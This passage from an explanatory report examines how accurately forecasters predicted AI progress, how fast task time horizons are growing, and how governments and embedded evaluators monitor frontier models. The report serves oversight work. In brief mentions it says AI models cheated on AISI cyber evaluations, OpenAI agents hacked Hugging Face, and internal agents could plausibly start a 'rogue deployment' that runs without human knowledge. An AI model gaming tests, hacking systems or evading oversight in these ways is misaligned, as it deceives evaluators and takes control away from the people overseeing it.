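Naam sets no threshold, but his argument implies that AI would be close to transforming the economy if its time horizons on employees' real tasks grew as fast as its horizons on benchmarks. Erdil would learn more from seeing AI do competent work that it previously could not do at all than from another gain on a familiar test. Todd expects superhuman performance on hard-to-verify tasks. This expectation can be tested on LMCA, where models should match the experts by mid-2028 if he is right. Cotra defines transformative AI by an economy growing ten times faster, which almost everyone would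 accept as evidence but which would come too late to help anyone prepare.

A milestone is also hard to interpret without a success rate. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later it reported that agents working unaided finished fewer than half of research tasks that take two to four hours. Both reports can be true, because a system that completes some tasks lasting days may still fail at many shorter ones.

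People may still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold that was written down in advance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and could not be more definite even with extensive access to private data.

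## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Many forecasters have published predictions about AI with numbers and dates, and some of those dates have passed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

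Todd took many of the forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which he takes part.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
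| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

On both benchmarks, Todd had predicted faster progress than most of the panel, so the typical forecast was even further off. But his revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. They mainly underestimated what AI can do and how much customers pay for it.

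Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. A delay of up to a year is a large error on a steep trend. If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow about sevenfold in a year.

### The older record

Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores since at least 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts for four benchmarks. The best model then scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, and the score was 50%. They also expected 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and the result was 67.5%. But image classifiers became robust to deliberately misleading pictures more slowly than the forecasters expected.

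The Forecasting Research Institute held a much larger tournament in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
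| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Although these forecasters underestimated AI progress, they overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected direct air capture to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide in 2024 as it did. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions in the tournament.

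AI researchers have moved their forecasts earlier as AI has progressed, but they have done so late. In the 2016 survey that Karnofsky discussed, they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by around 2061, and the 2022 survey gave almost the same date. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, the date was 2047. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. In October 2026, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, 28 years earlier than forecast, though formal validation could take several years.

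Experts who joined LEAP in 2025 expected this sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict the progress in mathematics.

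### Would simply extending the trend have done better?

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. However, most of the questions were not about AI, and many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, where simple rules have an advantage.

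LEAP's latest published forecasts allow a more direct comparison. As Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The year had 255 days left, so a trend forecast is:

1.5 hours × 2^(255/doubling time in days)

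METR had published its faster doubling times in January, so the panellists could have used them.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Public, median | 3 hours |
| Experts, median | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters, median | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months (METR's original trend) | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days (models since 2023) | 5.8 hours |
| Todd | 6 hours |
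| Doubling every 89 days (models since 2024) | 10.9 hours |

The experts and superforecasters predicted almost exactly what the old trend implies. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The horizon had already grown by nearly as much as they had expected for the whole year. In October, Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours was on track. If he is right, the 131-day trend will have been more accurate than all three groups and roughly as accurate as Todd.

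Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that horizons had doubled every 210 days historically but every 135 days in 2025. On METR's revised scale, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 3.6 hours in August 2025. Extrapolating from there to February 2026 gives 6.6 hours at the slower rate and 9.2 hours at the faster one. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, although the margin of error easily includes both figures.

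Forecasters who trusted trends still had to decide which one to extend. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he often chose a figure halfway between the old pace and the faster one that began in 2024. He also overlooked that, on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

Todd's FrontierMath forecast shows how much that matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored about 1% on the test, and GPT-5 scored 25% in August 2025. In log-odds, the scale behind Epoch's index, the score rose from −4.6 to −1.1 in about 14 months, or 0.25 a month. Another 17 months at that rate would bring the log-odds to about 3.1 at the end of 2026, a score of 96%. Even a straight line in percentage points gives about 54%, well above Todd's 32%. This calculation benefits from hindsight, because two points are little evidence for a trend and few people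 were extending log-odds in August 2025. The log-odds projection was also too high at first, giving 52% for the end of 2025, when the score was 40%.

Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years and stood at $9 billion at the end of 2025. Another year of growth at that rate would bring it to $90 billion, which is what superforecasters expected for Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

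People who extended trends also did well at predicting when AI would become good at forecasting. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. The forecaster Robert de Neufville doubted in 2025 that language models were the right tool for the job, but in August 2026 he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that he now thought they were close to human performance. He also reported that the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish AI agents from skilled humans on its own benchmark. In another tournament, ten professionals led the ten best bots by 20 points per question in mid-2025. In summer 2026 the professionals led by only 0.26 points, which *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found was not statistically significant, so the bots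 had drawn level but not yet won.

Extrapolating a trend doesn't always work. The compute trend OpenAI described in 2018 stopped holding within three years. In 2021, forecasters had hardly any trend in MATH scores to extrapolate, because the benchmark was only a few months old.

### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for its authors to grade them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the actual pace of progress on each quantity with the pace in the scenario, where 100% means exactly on schedule. It put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026. A preliminary analysis in July raised that estimate to about 75%.

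| Quantity | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (from Todd) |

The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% by grouping the predictions into categories first. Without the grouping, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but they consider this a worse indicator.

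The choice has a large effect on any date derived from the grade. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. It would take 55 months at 58% of the scenario's pace, arriving in November 2029, or 38 months at 84%, arriving in June 2028. Both dates assume that the relative pace stays constant.

Because the project's original chart contained an error, the same measurements also received two different grades. The 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace of the published curve, but at 104% of the pace of a central run of the project's model.

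By August, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70–90%, but they had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The SWE-bench prediction was among the scenario's worst misses, so some of the improvement may come from the change in what they graded. The largest remaining error was about how much attention the public pays to AI. The scenario also predicted that China would concentrate its AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. Neither error is much evidence of how fast the technology is improving, and Lifland and colleagues conceded that perhaps they should have left public attention out.

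### Dates that moved later, then earlier

When *AI 2027* was published, none of its authors had a median forecast of 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The other authors' medians were later still. A forecaster's median can be years later than their most likely year if they think AI might take decades.

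AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with the new medians. It also lists the medians, and those below are for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row subtracts the shift of about a year and a half announced in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

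| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo moved his dates later because events were running behind the scenario. Lifland moved his after correcting errors in the original model and seeing METR's trial, which found that AI slowed developers down. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new model in December 2025 then put fully automated coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point.

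Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed direction in April 2026. New models had stayed on the faster time-horizon trend, and both men shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. His median forecast for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, they moved their forecasts earlier again, and they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

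Forecasters can reasonably change direction, because if they could predict which way their next revision would go, they should have made it already. But if the November forecasts are roughly right, the dates forecast in April 2025 were better than those forecast in January 2026, and the forecasters read too much into a few slow months.

The two records look very different over a longer period. Kokotajlo's median has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since November 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. He moved it to 2050 in July 2022, admitting that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". By the end of 2024 it had reached 2032.

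### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasts were much too early. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, notes in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that this did not come true and that Musk now expects AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times and got no reply.

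*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, counts only one success among five prominent predictions whose deadlines have passed. Besides Musk's, the failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. This is far harsher than Todd's verdict on company leaders. The website collects the most prominent predictions, which are more likely to be extreme, and treats a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure, whereas Todd gives credit for being nearly right. His approach is fairer when the question is how fast AI is moving, but a company that relied on the original date would still have planned for the wrong time.

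Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this as a testable prediction and gave it about a 6% chance. Company leaders can misjudge their own businesses too. OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below its earlier projections in October, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

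People who follow AI closely have sometimes overestimated progress, even on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed a survey in which the forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%. The result was 81%. The same forecasters underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but METR's estimate for GPT-5 that month was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

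### Related questions and short horizons

The number of underestimates makes the case against superforecasters look stronger than it is, because all four questions in the tournament table depended heavily on how fast language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that would probably get all four wrong. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, which would favour the experts' view of AI by a factor of about 65 if the questions were independent. A single question favours the experts by a factor of only two to four. Todd's list has the same weakness, because better models raise FrontierMath scores, coding scores and revenue together.

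It is also easy to find a successful forecaster afterwards, because some of the thousands of public predictions will be right by luck. Schmidt was right about mathematics, but he may have been lucky. LEAP avoids this problem by recording everyone's answers in advance. Disagreement between its experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts.

Eighteen months of results are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for the 2030s. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so picking the best short-term forecasters would not settle who is right about the dangers. LEAP's experts also gave different answers for the near and long term. Their forecast for the end of 2026 implied a doubling time of about seven months, but they did not expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until about 2030,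 which implies at least 18 months per doubling. They must have expected the trend to slow sharply after 2026, and the forecasts scored so far can't be used to test that expectation.

Some long-range questions are hard to interpret even before anyone can score them. LEAP defines the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as when most of its panellists agree that it exists. Among experts who expect this before 2100, the median forecast is 2050. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, argues that a similar question mixes up what people believe about AI with what they believe about the panel. The institute corrected its description of that question but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

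The next batch of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts put it at 9%.

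## How do governments find out how fast AI is improving?

In 2021, governments had no way of tracking AI comparable to their monthly inflation figures. Officials who wanted to understand it usually convened a group of experts. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic considered this too slow and haphazard for a technology that kept taking governments by surprise.

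Whittlestone and Clark pointed out that much of the necessary data was already public. Researchers published benchmark scores, and scaling laws gave a rough idea of what future systems could do. Governments could collect these figures, test commercial systems, and track who was using AI and who controlled the computing power. They would need to repeat the measurements regularly, because a single one can't show a trend. Whittlestone and Clark wanted officials to do much of this work themselves, so that some civil servants would understand the technology well enough to advise the rest.

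They also predicted that otherwise companies would know more and more that governments didn't, and that new AI products would catch policymakers unprepared and lead to hurried laws. The private sector would pay for its own measurement schemes, which would serve narrow commercial interests.

Much of this monitoring now exists, but governments do only part of it. Testing is the most developed part. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also analysed 177,000 tools used by AI agents and run a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity. But the main public data on benchmark scores, chips and training compute come from Epoch AI, and the main data on time horizons come from METR. The prediction about commercial schemes was only partly right, because both organisations are nonprofits, though Google DeepMind funded the research behind Epoch's index and METR relies on AI companies for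 access to their models.

### What the government institutes test

AISI has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. For two years it shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states that AISI published the first public overview on 18 December 2025.

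That overview, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, applies METR's method to cybersecurity. The length of task that models could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes at the start of 2023 to over an hour by the middle of 2025. It doubled roughly every eight months, which AISI treats as an upper bound on the doubling time. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. Experts estimated the task lengths, a weakness these results share with METR's longest tasks. AISI warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

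The eight-month figure soon went out of date. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete had been doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased over time. If the true doubling time was four months, task length would grow eightfold in a year, while an official relying on the December report would expect it to grow 2.8-fold. By late October, AISI's list of publications included many studies of particular models and risks but no second trends report.

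AISI has found problems with its own measurements too. Tests usually limit how much computing power an AI agent can use, and raising that limit changes how fast the best models appear to be improving. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has worked with the UK's AISI since the two governments agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In July 2026 they found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models on cyber skills. Officials can use such comparisons to see where a country or company stands. To measure a trend, an institute has to give many models the same tests over several years.

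In July, AISI estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Tracking this gap helps governments judge how soon a dangerous ability might become available to everyone.

### Expert reviews and legal disclosures

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research for governments. AISI coordinated the interim edition of May 2024, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. The report's experts include nominees of 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD. It draws on more evidence than one institute could produce, but it can't include findings until other researchers publish them.

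Some laws require AI companies to disclose information about their models. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their models, including the training compute, and the EU AI Office can request these documents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a report with each new leading model. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Each disclosure covers only one company, so officials have to combine them to see how fast the industry is advancing.

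In March 2025 METR advised the US government to prepare for mandatory reporting of the largest training runs. It also recommended measuring how far leading developers had automated their own research. METR measured this at Anthropic in 2026, but needed the company's consent to do so.

Nonprofits also advise governments directly. METR works with AISI and gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than the AI Office's starting budget of €46 million.

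### How old is the information?

The delay between a model's arrival and a published measurement of it ranges from days to many months. The table includes METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside four companies.

| Channel | What it measures | How often | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluations of single models | Mainly cyber skills | Around some major releases | Same month for Claude Mythos Preview |
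| AISI's trends report | Two years of tests in several fields | Once, in December 2025 | About two months after the newest models |
| International AI Safety Report | Existing research | Roughly yearly | Depends on the research reviewed |
| Disclosures required by law | One developer's models and risks | At release, quarterly or on request | Up to about three months for internal risks |
| Epoch AI's index | Benchmark scores | As results arrive | Same month for Claude Fable 5.2 |
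| METR's time horizons | Length of tasks models complete | As METR tests models | About a month for Claude Mythos Preview |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Internal agents at four companies | Once, with a repeat planned | Nine weeks after the assessment period |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | AI's effect on the pace of research | Once | One week after the work ended |

If time horizons double every 131 days, a two-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 1.4, a six-month-old figure by 2.6, and a year-old figure by about seven. A yearly review's figures for the best models can therefore be badly out of date, but its growth rate can still be useful. Officials can use that rate to update the figures, as long as the pace hasn't changed in the meantime.

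### What do officials know about the pace?

Legislators are talking about AI more, but that doesn't show they know how fast it is improving. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* reports that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings worldwide rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023.

Some legislators hear about AI from experts at hearings and briefings. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Two weeks earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had planned a private, bipartisan briefing on AI risks, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra were to speak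 for an hour. Senators could learn a lot from them, but all three are known for taking the risks seriously, and the format left little time for people who expect slower progress.

There is little direct evidence about what officials believe. In one example, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, said in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026.

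*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) quotes this remark but concludes that Europe has limited strategic awareness of frontier AI, meaning a limited ability to monitor AI's progress and work out its consequences. The paper compares the EU AI Office with AISI, which started with £100 million and received a pledge of another £240 million in 2025. The AI Office has less than half of AISI's initial budget, although it covers a much larger population and has stronger legal powers. It also recruits less flexibly and has no mandate for defence or national security.

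In the EU, France had grouped existing bodies into an AI security institute, which critics considered less flexible than AISI. Germany had expert units in several ministries but no equivalent institute. Britain had at least 300 people working on AI policy and strategic awareness, according to informal estimates. Negele and colleagues think the EU could close the gap with Britain fairly easily, because it lacks political will more than expertise.

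Their evidence is good for comparing institutions but less useful for judging what individual officials know. Staff in a small office can read METR's and Epoch AI's public results, and ministers can ignore a large office's findings. Von der Leyen's remark suggests that a leader with limited capacity to monitor AI may still expect very fast progress. Negele and colleagues think AI could plausibly match people at most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier.

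A more direct test would be to ask legislators and officials how long a task AI can complete and how quickly that length is growing. Officials who asked AI experts might still have received an outdated answer, because the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's April 2026 survey gave forecasts that matched METR's older, slower trend.

### The gap between internal and public models

Officials who looked only at released models would miss recent progress, because companies often use a model internally long before they release it. METR therefore argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that developers should disclose dangerous capabilities and safety policies for internal models too, and that whistleblowers should have stronger protection.

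External testers have usually examined the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by testing the model alone.

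If companies always released models three months after building them, public data would show the right growth rate, but three months late. With time horizons doubling every 131 days, internal models would have time horizons about 1.6 times as long as public ones. A growing gap between internal and public models would be more misleading. If a company kept its best models for its own research, public scores could level off while its internal progress sped up.

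Whittlestone and Clark's proposal would not have solved this problem, because they expected governments to test what an ordinary customer could buy, without privileged access to companies' information. AISI has gone further by testing some models before release.

Companies' risk reports can describe internal models, but readers may be unable to check the claims. In May, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

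### Evaluators inside the companies

In METR's spring pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the outside group access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about the pace of progress. METR judged that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet make one very hard to stop.

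The companies could not veto the final report, but they could redact private information or leave the pilot without anyone knowing. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, which is a drawback for anyone studying the pace of AI progress, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since reported very different trends.

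In September, leaders of AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement with METR in October. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious users and some, such as details of its computing power, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would examine the unpublished material and publish their conclusions.

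EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that the company can't veto publication.

Removing a company's veto doesn't guarantee that the public will see more evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but METR's team based the review solely on the company's internal risk report. METR's November assessment of research acceleration drew on much more confidential material, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR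 had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers learned more from the November assessment but had to take more of it on trust.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for that trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to the social ties between METR's staff and AI company employees, and to the research centre METR shares with some of those employees. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR's account of its spring pilot supports part of this criticism. In it, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had affected the pilot's design and how hard it pushed back on redactions.

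Gyges wrote before the October announcement. The announcement answered the objection about vetoes but gave METR no power over Anthropic's decisions. An evaluator needs power over a developer's decisions to stop a dangerous project, but not to measure how fast AI is improving. Access to the right data and freedom to publish unwelcome results matter more for measurement.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate urgent concerns. It recommends that evaluators cover at least the monitoring of AI agents, security controls and model alignment. This minimum doesn't include the pace of research, so a company could follow the recommendation without telling governments whether its progress had sped up. Apollo Research's *Principles for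 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

### METR's case for public evidence

METR has published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. After its spring pilot, it had already called for periodic outside assessments across the industry and clearer standards for what companies should disclose to evaluators and the public.

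Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to rely on evaluators to verify companies' safety claims. Auditors can check a company's accounts because they have agreed methods, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether an advanced AI would try to undermine human control. Researchers need to see the evidence to develop such methods. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra also objects that evaluators have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish.

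Tadepalli suspects that much of Anthropic's faster progress comes from extra computing power for experiments, while Cotra gives more weight to AI labour. Outsiders could test both explanations if Anthropic published how its use of computing power had changed.

Anthropic also has a serious reason for secrecy. It told METR that the redacted evidence would help other developers move faster. If so, publishing everything could speed up the progress that governments are trying to understand. Companies could instead give the evidence to a regulator in confidence, but legislators and outside researchers would then have to trust the regulator's interpretation.

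## How much do decision-makers need to know, and for which decisions?

Better evidence about AI progress is useful to a government only if it changes what someone does. People who work on AI policy disagree about how often it would. Some think legislators can't write sensible laws without understanding how fast AI is improving. Others think legislators could act well with only a rough idea.

### Laws take longer than models

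Congress can take several years to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei expects AI to go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. He worries that even the steps policymakers are now taking are at least a year behind the technology. On this view, legislators must understand how fast AI is improving, because a law has to suit the AI that exists when it takes effect.

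If time horizons double every 129 days, close to METR's estimate of 131 days for models since 2023, the length of task AI can complete grows about 50-fold in two years (5.7 doublings). If they double every seven months, it grows about 11-fold. The table starts from the horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026.

| Time until a law takes effect | Horizon, doubling every 129 days | Horizon, doubling every 7 months |
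|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 107 hours | 72 hours |
| 1 year | 284 hours | 131 hours |
| 2 years | 2,020 hours (a working year) | 431 hours (2.6 working months) |
| 3 years | 14,400 hours (7 working years) | 1,410 hours (8.5 working months) |

For slow decisions, the rate of improvement matters more than the current level. If an official knows the rate but thinks today's horizon is half its true length, the forecast for two years ahead will also be half what it should be. If the official knows today's horizon exactly but assumes a doubling time of seven months when the true figure is 129 days, the two-year forecast will be too low by a factor of 4.7. The two errors are equally large at about eleven months. For deciding whether to use a particular model next month, the current level matters more.

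Legislators can know how fast AI is improving and still not know what to put in a law. Amodei writes that Anthropic could see where AI was heading in 2023 and 2024, but not what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic's voluntary safety rules ran into the same problem. Amodei says under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the effort can easily go to things that matter little, while some of the biggest risks are left out. He therefore supported disclosure laws first, and now wants mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block unsafe ones.

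Some critics also distrust the source of the warning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic's interests are a good reason to examine Amodei's proposed remedies closely, but a weaker reason to doubt the rate of progress, because outsiders also measure it.

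### Do detailed predictions change policy?

Anton Leicht's *Powerless Predictions*, written the month after *AI 2027* came out, argues that detailed forecasts have barely affected AI policy. He thinks that forecasters are often right about the general direction and that many organisations now draft and lobby for policies, but that almost nobody works out what the forecasts imply for political strategy.

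He blames this gap for several defeats. Safety campaigners in 2023 and 2024 failed to predict that AI's growing economic value would change governments' incentives and undermine the international safety summits. They did not expect their close alignment with political parties to make AI policy more polarised, which he links to the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. They also underestimated how imprecise rules based on training compute would become, which he says contributed to the veto of SB 1047, a California safety bill.

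Some people think the field already does too much forecasting, because many details are almost impossible to predict and many others would not change what any official does. They think forecasters would achieve more by meeting policymakers and preparing plans for a sudden shift in political will.

Leicht still wants forecasts. He thinks AI policy advances in short windows, such as the period after the first major misuse of AI or the first obvious job losses, and that advocates have to predict these windows to be ready for them. He urges each organisation to bet on one narrow prediction. A group that expects job losses to come first would build alliances with unions and develop labour policies in advance, even though a wrong bet could leave it nearly obsolete. This could work for a movement whose many organisations make different bets. A government can't do the same, because it has only one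 labour ministry, and no other ministry would have a different plan ready if that one bet wrongly.

Events in 2026 support Leicht's point about windows. Amodei credits much of policymakers' new openness to Claude Mythos Preview, which showed that leading models pose real risks to cybersecurity. This visible danger persuaded policymakers after years of rising capability trends had failed to. But officials who start learning about AI only after such an event have less time to use the window well.

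### The Swift Centre's competition

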